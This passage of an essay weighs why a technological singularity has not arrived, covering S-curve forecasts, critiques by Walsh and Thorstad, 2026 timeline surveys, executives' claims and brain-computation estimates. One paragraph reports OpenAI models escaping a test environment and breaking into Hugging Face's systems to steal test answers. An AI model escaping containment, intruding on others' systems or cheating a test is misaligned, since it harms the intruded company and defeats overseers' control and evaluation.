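Falling research productivity does not by itself rule out an explosion, because machines might take over the research. The eighteen-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings, and over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore yielded about five doublings of output, a ratio economists call the returns to research. If computers did the research, and twice as many transistors meant twice as much research, the supply of research would grow much faster than its difficulty, and progress would speed up. Both assumptions are generous, because a chip factory takes years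 to build however clever its designers are.

### S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis expects growth to stop rather than merely become expensive. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that every exponential trend in nature turns out to be the beginning of an S-curve:

*X*(*t*) = *M*/(1 + *e*^(−α(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. The rate of growth depends on how much growth has happened and how much remains, so the curve starts like an exponential and flattens as it approaches *M*. By the time it differs from the exponential by 15%, it has reached 13% of the ceiling, and only about a sevenfold increase is left. Modis estimated that the trends Kurzweil expected to take off had at most a fourteenfold increase left.

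That estimate assumes the curve is already starting to bend. The early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about its ceiling, as Modis's own work on world population shows. A curve fitted to the years from 1900 to 2009 levels off this century, while one fitted to the past two thousand years levels off around 2700, at 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75%.

Unlike most people in this debate, Modis made forecasts specific enough to check. He expected the number of transistors per processor to grow at most eightfold before Moore's law reached its ceiling in the late 2020s. He cited Intel's Poulson, a new processor with 3.1 billion transistors, which put his limit at about 25 billion. Apple's largest processor of 2022 had 114 billion, on two pieces of silicon joined together. Modis also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to stall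 at 33% of the population, but by 2022 about two thirds of the world was online.

Modis did better with a list of turning points in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, which Kurzweil had used as evidence of acceleration. Modis showed that an exponential fitted to the list predicted infinite change by about 2023, while his S-curve put the next turning point in 2033. People can disagree about whether machines that prove famous theorems mean that this turning point came early.

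### Superhuman machines without a runaway

The AI researcher Toby Walsh accepts much more of the case for a singularity than Modis does. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, by 2046 or 2056. Such AI would be a singularity by Vinge's definition. Walsh doubted only the mechanism Good proposed for it, arguing that AI probably would not improve itself at a runaway pace.

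One of his reasons is that improvements could continue forever and still add up to very little. If each generation of machines improves by half as much as the one before, the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never exceeds 2, so intelligence never more than doubles. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered that other series with shrinking terms have no limit. For example, the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … eventually exceeds any number.

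That is true, but the sum grows very slowly, and it needs more than 12,000 terms to reach 10. At one improvement a day, a machine following this series would take 34 years to become ten times as intelligent, which is too slow to be called an explosion. Walsh's series and Yampolskiy's are both only illustrations, and the real rate of improvement has to be measured.

Walsh considered one of his strongest arguments to be that being good at a task differs from being good at improving. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this did nothing to improve the algorithm that trained them, which people improved slowly. He added that people also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning. Yampolskiy replied that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research, but conceded that the objection was probably still the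 best of the six in Walsh's paper. The reply works if "everything" includes research, but Walsh's point would still hold for a machine that was superhuman at many tasks and mediocre at research.

Walsh also warned that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Yampolskiy answered that an old processor too slow to transcribe live speech could do so if it ran faster. Each example favors its author's argument because extra speed helps only a machine that already has a suitable method.

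### Thorstad's five arguments

The philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the claim that self-improving machines would then become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad first argues, reasonably, that anyone who predicts such growth needs excellent evidence. Much less evidence would be enough to predict a singularity in Vinge's sense, which requires minds greater than ours but not a thousand times greater.

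Thorstad then compares research to fishing in a pond. The easy fish are caught first and the rest are hard for anyone to catch, so he argues that replacing human researchers with machines does not help. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. He also cites the eighteen-fold figure for chips against Bostrom, who had assumed that computers improved exponentially under roughly constant effort.

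Thorstad is right that the effort was not constant, but correcting this changes Bostrom's model less than Thorstad suggests. Bostrom measures difficulty by the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Effort rose eighteen-fold while the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold. The effort needed for a given percentage increase therefore rose, but if the unit is one transistor, the effort needed to add another fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

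The case for a Singularity then depends on intelligence growing in step with transistor counts, and Thorstad argues that it doesn't. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil.

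Whether progress in chess and Go counts as linear depends on the scale. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Each further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Walsh had made the same observation about intelligence in general, that exponential growth becomes a straight line when measured in logarithms. Linear gains can also take machines past human level, as they did in chess, where programs went from beginners to players that no human can beat.

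Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Improving AI involves mining, building factories and generating electricity, and any of these could be the slow tenth. Bottlenecks therefore limit the speed of progress, but the argument doesn't establish that the limit is low. A tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, which might be more than people could follow.

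His last argument is that physics and finite resources eventually stop every growth process. That is true, but the brain shows that physics allows human intelligence on far less power than a single AI chip uses, and evolution is unlikely to have stopped exactly at the physical limit.

Thorstad also discusses the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that small increases in design ability lead to large increases in what designers can build. Chalmers's example was the gap between an average person and Alan Turing, who designed a computer. Thorstad observes that this is a single case from the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that the pattern would last through many rounds of improvement.

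These arguments give good reasons to doubt Bostrom's timetable, but they explain poorly why the Singularity has not arrived. They mostly describe what would slow machines down after they had begun to improve themselves. Diminishing returns, for example, could greatly weaken an intelligence explosion, but could not have delayed its start.

### The singularity that ran out of people

If each discovery takes more researchers than the last, progress depends on the supply of researchers, and for most of history that depended on the number of people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them to a formula:

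*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

*N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population becomes infinite. The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years.

In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues derived their formula from the assumption that people, who can talk to one another, instead form ever larger coalitions against nature. The growth rate then rises with the population, and each doubling takes half the time remaining until doomsday.

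Von Foerster and his co-authors were partly joking. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite number of people, and the paper told readers that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve because they would be "squeezed to death". The paper's serious purpose was to argue for birth control.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
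| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years, world population ran slightly ahead of the formula. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 paper *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it ahead in 1994. Population then fell behind as the formula's curve turned sharply upwards. Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted the birth rate cut to about half, and it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

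The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2019 that the world was on course for a singularity until about 1960. More people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. This loop made the world economy double in less and less time, on a path that pointed to infinite growth early in the twenty-first century. It broke when families in richer countries chose to have fewer children than they could feed. Extra wealth then went into machines such as tractors, which can do the work of many farmers but can't invent anything. AI could restore the loop, because money would buy machines that do research, and their discoveries would earn more money.

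Alexander's date is compatible with a population that was ahead of the formula until the 1990s, although the two seem to conflict. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and then fell, but the total had started above the curve and stayed there for another generation. A bigger difficulty is that estimates of the ancient economy are largely guesswork. The trend also looks straightest on a graph that counts years backwards from 2020, and choosing a later date changes the trend's shape.

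The loop would not have reached infinity even if families had stayed large. The formula requires a growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − *t*) in year *t*, which passes 4% a year in 2002 and 14% in 2020. No large country has grown faster than about 4% a year through births alone. Human biology would therefore have broken the loop about forty years after falling birth rates did, so falling birth rates explain only the timing of the end of accelerating growth.

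Alexander's reading is more persuasive as an account of what might come next. Raising and educating a researcher takes about 25 years and a lot of money, whereas a laboratory can copy a trained AI model in minutes and run as many copies as it has chips for. Whether that would restart the acceleration depends on the returns to research and on how much of a researcher's work the copies can do.

### Deliberate delay

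People may also decide to wait. Modis thought that societies rein in dangerous trends, often without meaning to. His best example is deaths on American roads, which stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year for six decades from the mid-1920s, while the number of cars rose sharply. He also thought that people who could give machines the power to overtake them would choose not to.

If only one laboratory held back, the others could still continue. Restraint also cannot explain why twentieth-century forecasts failed, because nobody then knew how to build the machines they predicted. For restraint to delay by years the forecast dates that have not yet passed, all the leading laboratories would have to stop together and stay stopped while computing and methods kept improving.

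## The view that nothing is late, or that it has begun

There may be no delay for slow chips, hard software or deliberate restraint to explain. Some people think the singularity is still on schedule because the best-known predicted dates for it have not passed. Others, including the heads of several leading AI companies, say it has already started.

### No deadline has passed

If the singularity is due by Vinge's date of 2030 or Kurzweil's of 2045, neither date has passed, so the first condition for explaining a delay is not met. Slower chips may be part of the reason it did not come sooner, but that would not make it late.

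This defence would be worthless if forecasters kept moving their dates back as the years passed, as Moravec did, but in 2026 several prominent forecasters moved theirs closer.

The most systematic survey is also among the more cautious. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports a survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute asked them about a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, measured against human performance in 2025, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

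The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Since these dates assume the event happens this century, the typical expert's overall chance is about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Someone with those expectations would agree that nothing is late yet, but would also think Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI very unlikely.

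The milestone is easier to reach than a singularity in one way and harder in another. A machine could reach it without being better than the best people at anything. But a machine that surpassed everyone at AI research, and so could start Good's intelligence explosion, would miss the milestone if it were mediocre at a single office job. The date also includes the time it takes most of the panel to agree.

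The panel's short-term forecasts soon looked likely to be too low. The institute asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI could complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic. This is little evidence about 2050, but the panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical proofs, which changed some people's minds.

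Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He argues that AI's weakness at developing new theory matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because laboratories mainly want methods that work and don't need to know why they work. The comparison is good, except that testing a training method can take far more chips than checking a proof by computer.

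The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects even faster progress. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasts moved in the right direction but puts the chance of arrival in 2027 below 50%.

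Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives 2040 as a median forecast for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil traces the disagreement with faster forecasts to whether better AI could keep producing better AI on a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives it more than 50%. In an earlier interview, *AGI is still 30 years away* (Patel), Erdil expected 2045 or later, and has since moved closer to the faster forecasts.

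Some close observers of the field did not join this shift. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal records from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in messy real work than on benchmarks. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years without becoming very different in kind. On either view, the singularity is further off than 2027 but not overdue.

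### What Hassabis, Musk and Altman said

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, ended a Google event in May 2026 by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because in the first the singularity is still ahead and in the second it has already begun. At Stanford in June, he said that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026), a forecast nobody can check until about 2036.

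On 22 July, Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X, in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. He did not define the word.

Three days later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on the Relentless podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). His fullest account of what he means is *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, in which he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that the singularity happens "bit by bit". In his account, people are amazed by each new ability, then get used to it, and then expect it as a minimum. He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval" form of self-improvement, distinct from a system that rewrites its own code without human help. He also predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, and this year's proofs support that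 prediction.

Altman compares progress to an exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is a difficulty for his claim, because an exponential curve has no special point. If *X*(*t*) = *e*^(*at*), then

*X*(*t* + *s*) = *e*^(*as*) · *X*(*t*)

so moving along the curve by a time *s* only multiplies everything by a constant. The view from 2026 is the same as the view from 1996, and "we are in the singularity" would have been equally true then. Solomonoff's equations are different, because their growth rate itself rises and they single out a date.

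Altman could answer that the curve has not changed but has now brought machines up to the human level. The claim then depends on how capable the machines are, and he does not seem to think they have passed us yet. A month before the podcast, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported his forecast that this was still to come.

### The replies

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed the threshold had been reached. According to Shivam in *AI singularity explained*, Russell pointed out that Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Yampolskiy, who had defended the singularity against Walsh, objected that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity".

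Altman's own chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to agree with them. In October, writing in a personal capacity, he joined the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others in urging governments to prepare before an intelligence explosion begins. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, they consider such an explosion uncertain because limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating all research and diminishing returns might each prevent it.

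Part of the argument was about control. Shortly before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. The author James Barrat took this as proof that AI had "slipped from our control" and sided with Altman. The cognitive scientist Marcus replied in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that a person had launched the test, that the usual safeguards were off, and that people can still shut these systems down. Although OpenAI's containment evidently failed, the break-in is poor evidence of a singularity because the models were still pursuing the task they had been given.

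Others objected that AI has no purposes of its own. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real singularity AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. The economist Ajay Agrawal said that AI systems "do not want anything". An AI's having its own goals matters for whether people keep control, but Good's mechanism does not require it, since a machine could design a better one on a laboratory's instructions.

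### Which definitions are met

Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the word. The main definitions give different answers.

| Definition | December 2026 | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | Partly met | Progress keeps accelerating over several generations of models, without more people or chips |
| Superhuman ability in every field | Unmet | AI outperforms the best people, not just the top tenth, in every field |
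| Progress that people cannot foresee or follow | Partly met | Good forecasters fail badly even one year ahead, and experts cannot explain the results afterwards |
| Merging with machines | Unmet | Implants make healthy people much better at thinking |

The loop Good described exists, because AI now does part of the work of building better AI, and METR found that this has helped speed up progress at Anthropic. A runaway also requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner, and to keep doing so without ever-increasing amounts of money and human judgement. If progress slowed again once spending levelled off, even "partly met" would be too generous a description.

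Today's AI lacks the ability to learn from experience on the job. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) gives this as a reason to think we are not in the singularity. Bostrom, who sees only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, is quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* comparing work with today's AI to work with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. This limitation is a serious handicap in most occupations, but it may not stop the loop of self-improvement. Leading laboratories now release a new model about every two months, according to figures Shivam cites, and each new model can learn from the work of the last.

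The claim that the Singularity has begun is easiest to reject when it means superhuman ability in every field, because one field where AI falls short refutes it. Marcus lists ten things that a machine as good as the best people should be able to do, and in the summer he counted at most two that AI could do. He also pointed to companies that had cut staff because of AI and were quietly hiring again. His count predates the autumn's proofs, but those were all in subjects where a computer can check the answer. Despite his 2030 forecast, Patel rejects the idea that current models could automate all office work (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026).

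Vinge's phrase "greater-than-human intelligence" is less clear than "every field". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue that there is "no single ladder" for people and machines to climb, since AI far exceeds us at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, there may be no date on which machines became generally more intelligent than people. Someone who counts only mathematics could then say that Vinge's event has happened, while someone who counts everything could agree on the facts and still deny it.

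The speed of recent progress surprised even people who expected it to be fast. Lifland and colleagues called the acceleration "very unexpected", and by Zvi's account Kokotajlo had given the recent trends about a 4% chance. Informed forecasts for AI that can do nearly all office work now range from 2027 to after 2050. But forecasters were also wrong by decades when computers were much slower and less capable, so their mistakes do not show that minds greater than ours are responsible. People can also still follow most of what happens. Mathematicians read the new proofs, though some find them difficult, and evaluators can measure what a new model does.

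Merging with machines has barely started. In his essay, Altman imagines high-bandwidth brain-computer connections as a possible breakthrough of the next decade. Marcus thinks Kurzweil's dream may take many decades or even centuries. If the singularity means this merger, it has not begun, but it is not overdue either.

### Whether anyone would notice

Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return, is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe but notices nothing at the time. Similarly, people might lose the ability to change course while daily life went on as usual.

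This is a good reply to anyone who argues that nothing can have happened because people still go to work and swim in lakes. It does not support Altman's claim, though, because life would feel the same if no crossing had taken place. An astronaut falling into a black hole who knew its mass and the distance to its centre could estimate when the crossing would come. For Good's kind of singularity, the equivalent measurements are how fast AI is improving, how much of that improvement is due to AI, and whether the work would continue without people.

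## How much computing a brain does, and whether machines have it

People who blame slow chips for the absence of a singularity assume that machines have less computing power than a brain. If machines already have as much, a lack of computing power cannot be the whole explanation. Published estimates of the brain's computing power range from about 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations a second, mainly because people disagree about which details of a brain matter to what it does.

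A brain doesn't perform arithmetic operations the way a chip does, so any figure for its computing power needs an interpretation. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rated brains by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right program, though a better program might need fewer.

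### Scaling up from the retina

The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, knew from robot vision that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes

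1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up the retina's computing by size gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. In the 1980s Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³.

Dividing 10¹⁴ instructions a second among 100 billion neurons gives each only 1,000. Moravec admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He was thinking of efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of a thousand neurons without modelling individual neurons.

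The retina also does more than Moravec counted. For example, it adapts to changes in brightness and anticipates where a moving object will be. Carlsmith examined two neural networks that predict the electrical pulses, or spikes, that leave the retina. They used roughly 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s for each nerve fibre, whereas Moravec had allowed 1,000. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. But nobody had shown that the networks needed to be so large, and predicting every spike may be much harder than doing the retina's job. Programs that recognise objects in larger, colour pictures run on about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which is less than what one of the two networks used for a small black-and-white image.

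### Counting signals between neurons

Kurzweil's best-known figure comes from counting synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. He assumed that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection can act 200 times a second. The product is 2 × 10¹⁶, which he rounded to 10¹⁶ operations a second. He also gave 10¹⁹ as an upper bound for simulating a particular person, allowing 1,000 calculations for each signal.

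Neurons fire much less often than that. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons fired 1.8 times a second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith therefore assumed between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, but allowed for up to ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes a second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

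One operation is enough to model a spike if the spike only adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. A hundred operations would also cover how the signal rises and fades.

The program must also work out when each neuron fires. That takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron with a very simple rule and about a million with Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, so the total for 10¹¹ neurons is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Learning adds little if it resembles the usual method for training artificial networks, which takes about twice as much computing as running them. Carlsmith guessed that the brain's other signals, such as hormones and the activity of non-neuronal cells, also add little, because most are slow or act on whole groups of neurons.

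He called this the mechanistic method. It depends heavily on counting a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one operation per update.

### More detail costs more

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), a report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimates how much computing power it would take to emulate a brain in real time at different levels of detail.

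| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s | Memory, terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Every neuron and connection | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Voltages in small compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| The above, with about 100 chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 |
| The above, with about 1,000 proteins and other chemicals | 10²⁶ | 10,000,000 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

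The second row should probably be 10¹⁹, since it is based on 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations per update and a thousand updates a second. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, participants thought the level of detail needed lay between the second and fourth rows, whose computing requirements differ by seven orders of magnitude.

The table shows the computing power needed to copy a brain, which may be far more than is needed to do what the brain does. Carlsmith illustrated the difference with Nvidia's V100 chip, which has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The V100 actually does about 10¹⁴, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. An estimate can also be too low if the model leaves out something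 essential.

### Estimates that avoid modelling neurons

Carlsmith's functional method starts from a machine that already does part of the brain's job, as Moravec did with the retina. An image classifier with roughly human accuracy on a standard test needs about 10⁹ operations per picture. People recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To extend this to the whole brain, Carlsmith had to estimate what share of the brain does the same work and how much computing the classifier would need to be as reliable as a person. He tried several values for both and got totals from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but described the inputs as "very made-up". The engineer Eric Drexler got 10¹² by comparing a speech-recognition system with a thousandth of the brain.

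The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply. Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, so a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, so a computer with the same power supply could do at most about 10²¹ such operations a second. This isn't a strict limit on the computing needed to imitate a brain, because one physical event in a neuron might take many operations to reproduce. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted nevertheless thought the true requirement was well below this limit.

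The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts estimated that signals cross between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections in the brain each second. Computers that move information at that rate do about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains have the same ratio of computation to communication. Carlsmith discussed this method only briefly and did not check its estimates.

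He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. He consulted more than thirty experts, but warned that those who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

### Dendrites that compute

The best argument for a much higher figure concerns dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives most of its signals. Signals that arrive close together on one branch can strengthen each other, and the branch can produce spikes of its own. Simple models leave this out and treat dendrites as only carrying signals to the cell body, which adds them up. Jason Moore and colleagues reported in 2017 that dendrites in the rat cortex spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

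David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, asked how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron. They gave random inputs to a detailed computer model of a large cortical neuron and trained networks to predict its output to the nearest millisecond. This took a deep network, with seven layers of 128 channels each in the version Carlsmith examined. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from how these receptors respond to voltage.

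The seven-layer network does about 9 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond it predicts. Carlsmith calculates that this comes to about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The second figure is two million times his central guess of 10¹⁵. It also roughly matches what the minority at the 1992 workshop suspected. They thought the fastest computers of the time, which did about 10¹¹ operations a second, might be ten billion times too weak, which would put the requirement at about 10²¹.

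There are several reasons to think 2 × 10²¹ is too high. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with few synapses. Applying the per-neuron figure only to the cortex, which has about 16 billion neurons, gives 3 × 10²⁰. Beniaguev and colleagues also said that a much smaller network might work. Their network already ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it imitated, so at least some of that model's complexity was unnecessary.

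We also can't tell how much useful computation a neuron performs from how much computing it takes to predict its behavior. Carlsmith pointed out that forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though we couldn't use the hurricane to do the supercomputer's work.

Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Carlsmith's employer and now head of Anthropic, offered a more general reason to expect a lower figure. Dendrites form a tree, so signals can combine only where branches meet, and there cannot be more of these combinations than inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a rule that takes ten operations, which makes 1,010 in total. If the inputs first pass through ten branches that each apply a ten-operation rule, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total rises only about elevenfold.

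This argument assumes that the program updates every input at every time step. Carlsmith's synapse count does not make this assumption, so it starts lower, and dendrites could multiply it by 100 or 1,000. But a neuron with a hundred branches, each needing about ten operations every millisecond, would use only about 10⁶ FLOP/s. For the whole brain that comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of his range. Dendrites are a good reason to take 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ seriously, but the case for 10²¹ depends on what they do having no simpler description.

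### What the machines of 2026 can do

Chips do more operations a second when they store each number in fewer bits, and Epoch AI reports that AI developers have been moving to shorter formats. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for signals at synapses, because most estimates of the information in a synapse's strength are about five bits or less.

Nvidia's H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The newer GB300 does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Its peak speed is therefore about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

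| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | H100s needed | Brains' worth in Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 15 million |
| Carlsmith, central guess | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1.5 million |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 150,000 |
| Carlsmith, top of main range | 10¹⁷ | 100 | 15,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, every neuron and connection | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| A deep network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 million | 0.75 |
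| Sandberg and Bostrom, voltages in compartments | 10²² | 10 million | 0.15 |

By most of these estimates, machines passed the brain in computing power some time ago. The supercomputer Roadrunner at Los Alamos exceeded 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, and a gaming card that lists for $999 now reaches Moravec's 10¹⁴ on 16-bit numbers. If Carlsmith's central guess is right, the richest laboratories have for eighteen years had enough computing power to run a mind, but not the program. A shortage of computing power could still explain why the Singularity has not arrived only if a brain needs about 10²¹ FLOP/s or more.

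### Memory and bandwidth

Fast arithmetic does not help if the chip cannot store the numbers or fetch them in time. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing that would take 1,250 of them, even if a single chip could do all the arithmetic. Sandberg and Bostrom's 8,000 terabytes would take 100,000. If Colossus 2 consisted entirely of H100s, its fast memory would hold 1,200 brains of Moravec's size or 15 of Sandberg and Bostrom's, far fewer than the table suggests.

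Moravec noticed that computers usually have about one byte of memory for each instruction they perform per second, and he found the same ratio in his figures for the brain. AI chips no longer fit this pattern. An H100 has one byte for every 12,500 operations per second, which suits programs that reuse each stored number many times.

Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, is less of a problem than capacity. An H100 can move about 3.35 terabytes a second. If every spike requires reading one byte at each synapse it reaches, simulating a brain would take 10 to 1,000 terabytes a second, which 3 to 300 H100s could supply. Chips read memory in blocks, so fetching scattered bytes wastes much of their bandwidth, but 1,250 chips would still have some to spare. Passing signals between chips may be harder, since Sandberg and Bostrom identified communication between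 processors as a major bottleneck in brain simulations.

So the hardware to match a brain probably takes about a thousand chips rather than one. A large laboratory can easily afford that, but an ordinary buyer cannot. A program that does a brain's work without copying its synapses might need much less memory. Some of the largest language models have about 10¹² parameters, a hundredth of Moravec's count of synapses.

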